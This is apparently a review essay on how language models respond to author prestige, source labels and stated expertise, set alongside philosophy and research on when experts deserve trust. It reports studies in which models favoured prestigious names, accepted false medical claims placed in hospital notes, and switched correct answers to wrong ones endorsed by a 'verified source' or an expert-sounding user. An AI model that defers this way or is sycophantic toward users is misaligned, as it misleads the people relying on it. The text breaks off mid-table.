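Language models respond to authors' names too, although they can judge papers without them. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on more than 1,000 economics papers with the authors and journals removed. All four gave higher scores to papers from higher-ranked journals. When the researchers added names to a smaller set of papers, three of the four models rated the same text higher under a well-known economist's name, and all four favoured authors from prominent institutions such as MIT.

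In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. The model played a journal's editor and then a specialist reviewer for ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each paper appeared under 40 invented names at four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university in the same state as each. With repetitions and a version that named no author, the audit produced 402,500 responses.

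Showing an author to the reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, lowered its rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. A less prestigious university raised the rate by 0.5 points compared with Harvard or Stanford. So on average, naming an invented author at an obscure university still led to fewer recommendations to reject than naming no author, the reverse of what happened to Inoua. GPT-4o-mini seems to have treated the presence of an author as a good sign, even though the invented authors had no record or reputation to lose.

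The prestige penalty on quality scores was small, about 1.0% from the editor and 0.6% from the reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained statistically significant after correction for running many tests. Most effects on rejection did not. One exception was the penalty women faced relative to men in rejection recommendations, which was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were near the point of rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline work.

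Before the audit, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers without internet access, because earlier versions or news coverage of the work had entered its training data. To hide the authorship, the researchers had to rewrite titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers. A model that receives a well-known expert's argument with the name deleted may therefore still be able to identify the expert.

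*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) tested nine models as reviewers of 252 machine-learning papers, changing only the author's details. Most comparisons between a highly ranked and a lower-ranked university ended in a tie, but when the scores differed, the highly ranked university usually won. For papers the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. One model cited the affiliation in its review: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

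Whole-number scores can hide weaker preferences. Ministral 8B gave tied scores to 94.2% of the same pairs. The researchers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. By that measure, the highly ranked university scored higher in 68.6% of comparisons and lower in 26.6%. These percentages count even tiny differences, so they don't measure how strong the preference is.

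### Nationalities and outlets

Some labels influence models without identifying anyone. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of a language model, for 192,000 ratings in all. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% no matter which model wrote the statements and which rated them.

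The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. In one example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow the Chinese government's position.

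Germani and Spitale argue that this is a shortcut rather than hostility to Chinese people. They think the models infer what view someone of that nationality would hold and then evaluate the statement from that viewpoint. Other results fit this explanation. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label than with unlabelled ones. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) similarly interprets the results as sensitivity to whether a position fits its source.

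A mismatch between speaker and opinion may be a reason to doubt that the speaker really said it, but it isn't a reason to think the opinion is wrong. If anything, testimony against what a speaker's government wants is stronger evidence, like an unfavourable conclusion in a drug-company study. Taiwan's status is partly a question of values, so there may be no single correct rating, but the arguments in the text were identical under both labels. "A person from China" could be any of more than a billion people, so the label doesn't let a model confirm who spoke, look up their record or hold anybody responsible.

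The name of a news outlet or journal does point to a track record. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets or journals. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly ranked the sources similarly. Some preferences were sensible. When choosing reading for a seminar, models picked the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A medical journal's editors know how to check a clinical trial, but there is little reason to expect them to judge image-recognition software well.

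Other preferences are hard to defend on any theory of evidence. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing between stories. Models also often weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date, which is the same information. But they consistently preferred journals with a higher H5-index, a measure of recent citations.

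Khan and colleagues tested models on real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Models had to choose one article per event, and most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices shifted towards the articles that now carried those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about the citations that models generate.

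The swapped labels worked because a model that trusts a label has not confirmed where the text came from. Real impostors could exploit the same weakness. Models generally trusted an outlet's web address or social-media handle about as much as its name if the two looked alike, which would help someone who registers a similar address. Models could also fail to recognize a genuine handle. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

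### When a reputation is evidence

Howell and colleagues consider whether their model was prejudiced or was making reasonable use of a clue. They accept that an author's university can ordinarily indicate something about the author's resources and past work. But in their audit the text was the same under every name, so they argue that the university added no information about the paper and that any effect it had was bias.

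That argument overlooks that the reviewer had less information than the experimenters. Howell and colleagues knew that the Harvard paper and the Bridgewater State paper were the same, but the model was given one paper with one affiliation. A reader can't tell from a paper's text alone whether the authors invented the data, ran the experiment as described or left out four failed attempts. If authors at one university are more careful about such things, the university's name is evidence about how the work was done. Changing only the name on a paper shows that the name influences the review, but other evidence is needed to show that the influence is too large.

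How large it should be depends on how much the reader can check. Suppose 80% of a famous author's papers are sound and 50% of an unknown author's, so the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. A reader who can't judge the content at all should believe the two at 80% and 50%. Now suppose both papers pass a check, and that sound papers are more likely to pass it than unsound ones:

| How many times as likely a sound paper is to pass | Famous author | Unknown author |
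|---|---|---|
| 1 (the check is useless) | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

After a paper passes a weak check, a famous author's name still adds 17 percentage points to the probability that it is sound, but after a very strong check the name adds less than one point. The name also matters little when a paper fails a strong check. If unsound papers are 100 times as likely as sound ones to fail, failing lowers the probability to 4% for the famous author's paper and 1% for the unknown author's.

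The percentages are invented, but they illustrate what would make reviewers' behaviour a bias. A finance reviewer can do a good deal to check whether data support a conclusion, so Smith's name should have mattered less there than in judging whether he had reported all his results. Researchers can also test whether names make reviewers more accurate. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, ratings from reviewers who saw authors' names and from those who didn't were about equally good at predicting which submissions would eventually be published. The reviewers who saw names had no clear advantage, even though journals that show names to reviewers might also favour well-known people, which should have made those reviewers' ratings more predictive. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see names. But agreeing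 because they recognize the same famous author doesn't make reviewers more likely to be right.

Some evidence points the other way. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study by Laband and Piette (1994), which found that journals accepted more papers from authors with ties to their editors, and that those papers went on to attract more citations. The editors may have recognized good work, but well-connected authors may also be cited because of their connections. Names also help expose conflicts of interest. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011 partly because reviewers couldn't assess these conflicts. At the web-search conference, 59 of 121 reviewers who saw names declared a conflict, compared with 47 of 121 who didn't see them, a difference that could be due to chance.

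Even when it is fair to use reputation, a model has to know what the reputation is worth, and its impression can be wrong. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 imaginary CVs for the people in their audit. It gave permanent posts far more often to academics at Harvard and Stanford than to those at the two less prestigious universities, although such posts are more common at less research-intensive institutions. That error is about careers rather than research quality, but a model that gets an easily checked fact wrong may also misjudge how much better Harvard's papers are.

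The case for ignoring names is strongest when a model can settle the question itself. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) varied whether a prompt credited a proposed answer to the model itself or to another assistant. Models rated answers slightly higher when told the answers were their own, but they corrected every wrong one under both labels. A model could likewise redo the blogger's sum with her name removed, but it could infer little from the professor's unexplained assurance if the professor's name were removed.

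## What credentials show about who is right

The professor of cardiology says that the blood-pressure drug is safe at any age but doesn't say why, so the weight of her statement depends mostly on her title. A title is a credential, or public sign of expertise, and different credentials show different things. Her medical degree shows that she completed medical training and passed the exams. Her post and publications show that other cardiologists once thought her work good enough to hire her or publish it. Her licence shows that a regulator allows her to treat patients, which usually means that she met a minimum standard and hasn't lost the licence since.

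A credential does not guarantee that a particular statement is correct. Grundmann notes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that degrees, awards and citation counts mainly reflect past competence. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

### Experts outside their field

Credentials are also weak evidence of who is right on subjects other than the one they were awarded for. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. An epistemic trespasser is an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks one or both. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found neither benefit. Larrick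 and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that superior performance in one domain generally transfers little to others. Being good at escaping checkmate, for example, does not make a chess player better than anyone else at detecting fraud.

Trespassing is harder to identify when a question belongs to several fields. One of Ballantyne's examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. In 1980 Luis Alvarez, a physicist with a Nobel prize, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had caused it. They had found a layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Many palaeontologists objected that the fossils showed a gradual decline. A reader who trusted credentials in palaeontology would have rejected the asteroid, which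 most scientists now accept as the main cause.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, or that the trespasser's skills transfer. He thinks they seldom succeed. The Alvarez team's skill at measuring trace metals did transfer to clay, but the team couldn't use it to show how quickly species had died out. A model can therefore split such a question, giving more weight to the team's credentials on the iridium and to the palaeontologists' on the fossils. This doesn't always work, because the smaller questions may cross fields too. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley add that even a trespasser with the right skills and evidence needs to judge well when to defer and to whom.

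The drug dispute also spans medicine and statistics. The professor's title is good evidence that she understands what the drug does to the heart, but a statistician with no medical training may be better at judging whether the trial included enough patients over 75 to detect extra fainting.

### Do people with more status give better answers?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts are more accurate within their own field. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people working in areas such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, the participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions on their subject, discussed them and answered again. The researchers knew the answers from sources such as unpublished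 experiments and regulators' databases.

The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were, and their ratings rose with years of experience. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops, before or after the discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them.

The results show a slightly stronger link between status and accuracy than that conclusion suggests. In nine of the 12 comparisons, the more highly rated people tended to be closer to the truth, and the average correlation between rating and accuracy was about 0.2. The groups had 13 to 25 people, too few to detect such a weak link reliably. If the link is real, the more highly rated of two experts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. The ratings measured reputation rather than degrees, and the two were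 clearly related in only two workshops.

Other studies that looked at credentials more directly found little evidence that they predict accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 41 who used the title "Professor" or "Doctor" did not clearly outperform the others, though people who had published at least one report or paper were better at judging their own uncertainty. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* asked participants which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Exploratory analysis found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but people who scored higher on a numeracy test tended to predict better.

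The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. They easily beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same questions, but among the experts, having a doctorate made almost no difference to accuracy.

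In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues picked out the most accurate 2% of thousands of volunteers and called them superforecasters. As a group, they remained unusually accurate in later years. Most were not professional analysts of the subjects they forecast, so their job titles would not have identified them.

### Why training helps in some fields

Trained people clearly outperform others at many tasks. A chess master beats a casual player almost every time, and few people would let an untrained pilot land their plane. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople, and that weather forecasters improve with experience.

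They attribute the weather forecasters' success to feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained, and everyone knows whose forecast it was. Someone who predicts that a country will break up within ten years may wait that long to find out, and can then say that the timing was slightly off. The weather also follows the same physical laws every year, so a lesson from last winter is still useful. Political forecasters see few comparable cases, and the conditions keep changing.

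One person's work can include both kinds of task. The professor sees within weeks whether a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure, and she has probably seen this hundreds of times. If an elderly patient faints at home three months later, she may never hear about it, and if she does, she can't tell whether the drug was responsible. So her experience is better evidence about whether the drug works than about whether it is safe for people over 75.

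### Weighting experts by their test scores

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method for judging experts by test results instead of status. Experts estimate quantities whose true values the organizers know or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once.

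Cooke calculates two scores from the answers. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would, by chance, miss the ideal pattern by at least as much as this expert did. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organizers can set it to zero for anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

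Suppose the blogger, a pharmacist and the professor each answer 20 questions about drug side effects. The counts and the informativeness scores are invented, and the accuracy scores follow from the counts:

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogger | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Pharmacist | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.48 |
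| Professor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 |

The professor gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them ten times out of 20, when about two would be expected. The blogger gets about 63% of the total weight, the pharmacist 37% and the professor almost none. Suppose the blogger puts the chance that the drug makes more than 5% of elderly patients faint at 70%, the pharmacist at 40% and the professor at 5%. A simple average is 38%. Cooke's weights give 0.63 × 70% + 0.37 × 40%, or about 59%.

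*Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways* reports a study that scored experts for accuracy and informativeness on 14 questions, which its organizers wrote from unpublished data. The organizers did not use publication records to decide who was eligible, because that could have excluded qualified people who seldom publish.

How much a test like this shows depends on its questions. Someone who estimates past side effects well may still be poor at predicting those of a new type of drug, and with only 14 or 20 questions, luck can affect the score a lot. Experts might also refuse to take part, though only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops did. A language model can't make the professor sit a test, but it can use the results if someone else has tested her.

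### Mizrahi's case against relying on experts

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a more radical conclusion from research on experts' accuracy. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, reasons as follows:

1. Arguing that a claim is true because an expert says so is weak unless the expert's saying so makes the claim significantly more likely to be true.
2. Research on expertise shows that it does not make the claim significantly more likely to be true.
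3. Such arguments are therefore weak.

Mizrahi is talking only about an expert's bare word. If the professor reports what most cardiologists think, he counts their agreement as the reason to believe her, and if she describes the trial data, he counts the data as the reason. He gives the example of Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two electrochemists who announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other scientists couldn't repeat the result, and anyone who had believed the two because of their expertise turned out to be wrong.

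How much a source that is right 55% of the time can tell us depends on the number of possible answers. Mizrahi defends the first premise by asking whether anyone would trust a watch with that accuracy. It would be a bad watch, but a random guess at the minute on a 12-hour dial is right only once in 720 tries, so seeing the watch would raise the probability of the minute shown from 0.14% to 55%. Similarly, a doctor who names one disease out of 20 equally likely ones and is right 55% of the time provides a lot of information.

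The second premise relies heavily on Tetlock, who studied experts forecasting politics and economics, where feedback is poor. Mizrahi's medical evidence counts against it. He cites an estimate that one diagnosis in 12 is wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient, so 11 in 12 are not. He also cites a hospital where emergency staff identified heart attacks with 75% accuracy by their own judgment and 95% with a step-by-step procedure. That is a good reason to use the procedure, but the staff's own judgment was still far better than a guess.

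Mizrahi also argues that nobody has to rely on an expert's word alone. If the expert has evidence, that evidence is a reason to believe her claim, and if she has none, her word is a poor reason. But a patient often has only the expert's word that the evidence exists and that it shows what she says it does.

Other critics have questioned his terms. According to Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, Marcus Seidel rejected Mizrahi's evidence as irrelevant and disputed his use of "expert" and "opinion", and the two argued at cross-purposes. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, thinks that on one standard account of these arguments, Mizrahi's thesis amounts to saying weak arguments from expert opinion are weak. *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* objects that an expert's testimony can't justify more confidence than the expert has. If a professor is 60% sure of a claim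 that turns out false, she has not failed, but a listener who took her word as settling the matter has made a mistake.

Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, defended the original argument against Seidel's criticism. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he added that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. That is a reason to trust experts less, but they can share novices' biases and still know far more. Mizrahi's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an expert's word alone is weak evidence on questions where experts in that field have a poor record.

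### Should an expert's view replace your own reasons?

Suppose the professor really is much more reliable about heart drugs than her patient. The patient may still have reasons for doubting the drug, and philosophers disagree about what he should do with them. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the professor's statement replaces the patient's reasons, so he stops weighing them, though he doesn't forget them. Arnon Keren holds a related view, on which trusting a speaker means not taking precautions against the speaker being wrong, such as checking what she says against your own evidence. On the total-evidence view, which Lackey defends in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the patient should add the professor's statement to his other evidence, as a jury does with an expert witness.

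Raz argues that people who weigh an authority's view against their own do worse than people who simply defer. Suppose a professor is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a patient on 60, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 42 questions, and the professor is right on 36 of those. The patient gets 90 right if he always defers, but only 80 if he sticks to his own view in a random third of the disagreements.

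Lackey replies that nobody has to pick the exceptions at random. If the patient overrules the professor only in three cases where he knows she is wrong, he gets 93 right. He can spot those cases only if he still considers his own evidence. Even if he should defer every time, he could do so because her view always outweighs his, without setting his own reasons aside.

The disagreement is clearest when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient can reject this because he trusts his belief that the dose is wrong more than his judgment that the doctor is a good guide. The doctor then stops being an authority for him. Lackey objects that the patient can only recognize the advice as absurd by comparing it with what he already knows about pills, which is the weighing that preemption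 was supposed to rule out. She also worries about people who never notice the absurdity. If a churchgoer takes his pastor as a moral authority and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men, then on Zagzebski's view he could count as rational for believing it.

The total-evidence view easily explains why a patient should doubt a doctor who says to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the chance that anyone needs that dose is one in a billion, and the doctor's statement makes it 1,000 times as likely, the chance is still only about one in a million. It is far more likely that the doctor misspoke or the patient misheard.

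Preemption is partly right. The professor has probably already considered most of what a patient could read about the drug, so a patient who adds his reading to her verdict may count the same evidence twice. Weighing also lets people talk themselves out of advice they don't like. But neither point applies to evidence the expert lacks. If the patient fainted twice last year and never told her, he should not set that aside. Preemption also gives him no way to choose between the experts if a second cardiologist calls the drug dangerous.

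The total-evidence view has a practical advantage for a language model. If a hospital's website lists a dose ten times the usual one, the model should suspect a misplaced decimal point, however authoritative the hospital is. It can do that only if it keeps using its knowledge of normal doses.

### Anderson's criteria

A layperson who accepts that experts deserve weight still has to decide which ones to trust. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers criteria that she thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can apply. She ranks expertise on a ladder, from lowest to highest:

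- laypeople;
- people with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied field;
- scientists with a doctorate in another field;
- scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking statistics;
- scientists with a doctorate in the field;
- those who regularly publish research in it;
- those whose current findings other researchers use;
- leaders of the field, who may have changed its theories or methods or won its main prizes.

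She thinks the weight of a person's testimony rises especially steeply over the top three steps of the ladder. Burgman's results give reason to doubt this, because among people who already worked in a field, standing predicted little about accuracy. The ladder is more useful for identifying people who are near the bottom for the question at hand.

Anderson also looks for signs of dishonesty, including conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. Finally, she asks whether experts answer to their colleagues. She distrusts those who hide their methods, go to the press before showing their work to other experts, promote theories that the public knows to be baseless, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In her example, a man says that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from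 four-legged animals to whales, and he just repeats that there are none. A reader who knows no biology can see that he hasn't addressed the evidence. If he had replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have passed this test, even though that reply is false.

A language model can quickly check much of a professor's record by searching for her publications, funding and replies to critics. These criteria differ in strength, though. Linus Pauling's mistake about vitamins is a good reason to doubt his medical advice but little reason to doubt his chemistry.

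Levy objects that in long-running disputes both sides have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped industry-backed campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. The ladder works for Seitz, who was a physicist and not a climate scientist. It works less well for Robert Malone. He did early research on the mRNA technology behind some COVID vaccines, and opponents of the vaccines cite his credentials. In a case like this, a reader needs to know how many other experts agree with him and how well his past claims have held up.

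### Checking a track record

To check an expert's track record, a person or a model has to find statements the expert made before the outcome was known, including the ones that turned out wrong. The wrong ones are harder to find because people repeat successful predictions and forget failures. The statements must also be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "regulators will add a warning for elderly patients within two years" rather than "the drug may cause problems in some patients."

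The next step is to compare the expert with someone who knows nothing. Suppose that 40 of the last 50 heart drugs proved safe for the elderly and ten did not. The professor endorsed 32 of the 40 safe drugs and eight of the ten dangerous ones. Four-fifths of her endorsements were correct, but someone endorsing drugs at random would have done as well on average, because four-fifths of the drugs were safe. She endorsed 80% of each group, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her endorsement provides no information about whether a drug is safe.

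A common measure of accuracy for experts who give probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two forecasters each predict ten events and eight of them happen, one who said 80% every time scores 0.16 and one who said 99% every time scores about 0.20. The second forecaster scores worse because they were too confident, even though both made the same number of correct calls.

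A short record of correct predictions can be the result of luck. If 1,000 commentators guess five yes-or-no outcomes by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Huang's *Track Records* uses a simulation to show how this kind of luck can mislead a whole community. Simulated scientists, whose records were all public, estimated how often a coin lands heads, using their own tosses and, in one version, the opinions of whoever had predicted best so far. Those who listened to the leaders ended up less accurate on average than those who used only their own tosses, because the early leaders were often lucky and their errors spread. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited 50 tosses before listening to anyone. The model is very simple, but it suggests giving a short run of successes little weight, even when the record is complete and public.

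Grundmann points out that historians, mathematicians and philosophers rarely make predictions that a layperson could test. Huang adds that the best scientists may have worse track records because they choose harder problems.

The hardest cases are those where experts still disagree about what happened. Levy's example is the recession that began in 2008. One study linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, and another to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. But other evidence suggests that total deaths tend to fall during recessions. An economist who predicted in 2008 that the recession would increase deaths may have been right or wrong, depending on which studies one believes. The same problem applies to experts who argued for or against COVID lockdowns, because people disagree about how to weigh the deaths prevented against the harm from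 isolation and lost work.

A model can still score the parts of a prediction that have a clear answer. If an epidemiologist forecast both the number of hospital admissions in April 2020 and the overall benefit of a lockdown, the model can check the first forecast against hospital records. It should leave the second out of the score, since marking it right or wrong would mean taking a side in the dispute it is trying to judge. For the professor, it could check whether regulators later restricted the drugs she had called safe, though this would miss any harm the regulators never noticed, such as old people fainting at home.

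## How language models respond to stated expertise

When a user asks about the blood-pressure drug, a model will seldom have access to the professor's past endorsements. It usually finds only her title, on a web page or in the user's message. Several experiments published in 2026 measured authority bias in models, the tendency to give a source's status more weight than it warrants. Most of them attached a title or another sign of status to an answer and counted how often models adopted that answer.

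### Students, residents and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared nine times, once alone and eight times with a line stating, without a reason, that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. Each subject had four ranks, and a person of each rank endorsed the correct answer once and a wrong answer once.

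A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right when nobody endorsed an answer. With endorsements, its accuracy was:

| Endorser | Endorser names the right answer | Endorser names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

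The physician had by far the most influence in both directions. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model also became more confident, although it was now wrong four times out of five.

The model did much worse when the first-year student named the right answer than when the student named a wrong one. Two Google models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B, showed the same pattern on these questions. The models seem to have treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose something else. That is a mistake if the student does better than guessing, because the student's choice is then at least weak evidence for that answer. So models can give too little weight to low-status opinions as well as too much to high-status ones.

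Gains and losses generally grew with rank across the other models and subjects, but there were exceptions. On the law questions, a third-year student influenced Gemma-3-12B slightly more than a law clerk did. Even wrong endorsements raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on the mathematics questions, by 18.5 points when they came from a high-school student and 11.4 points when they came from a professor. The model initially got only 29.5% of these questions right, so its answers may have been close to guesses that almost any extra line could change.

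Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason step by step are about as susceptible as other models, but their method can't establish this. They measured the probability that each model gave to each answer letter without letting it write out any reasoning first, so the reasoning models couldn't use step-by-step reasoning to check the professor's wrong answer. All 11 models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

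Writing style seems to affect models in much the same way as titles. The researchers collected correct answers written in expert and beginner styles, with no titles attached, and recorded how a model's internal activity differed between the two. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity as it ran, wrong endorsements from people with high titles misled it less. A text that sounds like a doctor's may therefore get some of the deference that models give to doctors.

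### False claims in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this kind of text in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. According to a commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, they tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, all containing fabricated medical information. Some prompts were real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers inserted one false recommendation. Others were health myths from Reddit or short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote.

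*Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters story on the website of the Philippine broadcaster DZRH, reports that the models accepted false medical information about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% of the time when it appeared in what looked like a real hospital note. The rate varied widely between models and was as high as 63.6% for some, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*.

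The higher rate for hospital notes doesn't prove that models give doctors more weight than they give Reddit users, because the two kinds of text contained different false claims. People have debunked many popular health myths online, and the corrections are probably in the models' training data, but no corrections existed for recommendations that the researchers had just invented. A single false line among dozens of true ones in a patient's notes is also harder to detect.

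Another part of the study kept the false claim the same. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral words and ten times with a named logical fallacy. In one of these, an appeal to authority, a senior clinician endorses the recommendation. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the false claim, but the appeal to authority made them more likely to. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by 19.8 points, according to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Models apparently reject "everyone says so" more readily than "a senior doctor says so". This difference is partly justified, because the opinion of a real senior doctor who has considered the case is evidence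 about a treatment.

### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

When a model agrees with a user who claims to be a senior clinician, it may be deferring to expertise, or it may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts. Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared the two in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In another version, the user claimed to be an expert in the field and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

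The source's note changed most of the answers that many models had previously got right:

| Model | Correct answers that changed to the source's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

On the five open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra tried four versions of the note, from a hedged suggestion to an answer from a verified source. In every model, the hedged version changed the fewest answers and the verified version the most. The models were therefore responding to how authoritative the note sounded, not only to the presence of an answer in the prompt.

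Users who claimed expertise usually had less influence than the verified source. The verified source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the expert user raised it by 0.8. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 34.5 points with the verified source and fell by 3.1 with the expert user. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

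Part of the difference could come from the wording, since "verified" implies that somebody checked the answer and "pretty sure" implies some doubt. In a further test on three models, the researchers quoted the same claim and changed only whether the speaker was "a verified expert source" or "the user". The source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 points. But this user no longer claimed any expertise, so part of the gap may come from expertise rather than from the distinction between a source and a user.

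To find out whether the two kinds of deference work differently inside a model, Kumar and Chopra measured its internal activity with and without the source's note and averaged the difference. The result is a "direction", a pattern of activity that goes with a source's endorsement. They found another direction for the user's endorsement in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered and counted how much less often it gave the endorsed wrong answer:

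| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
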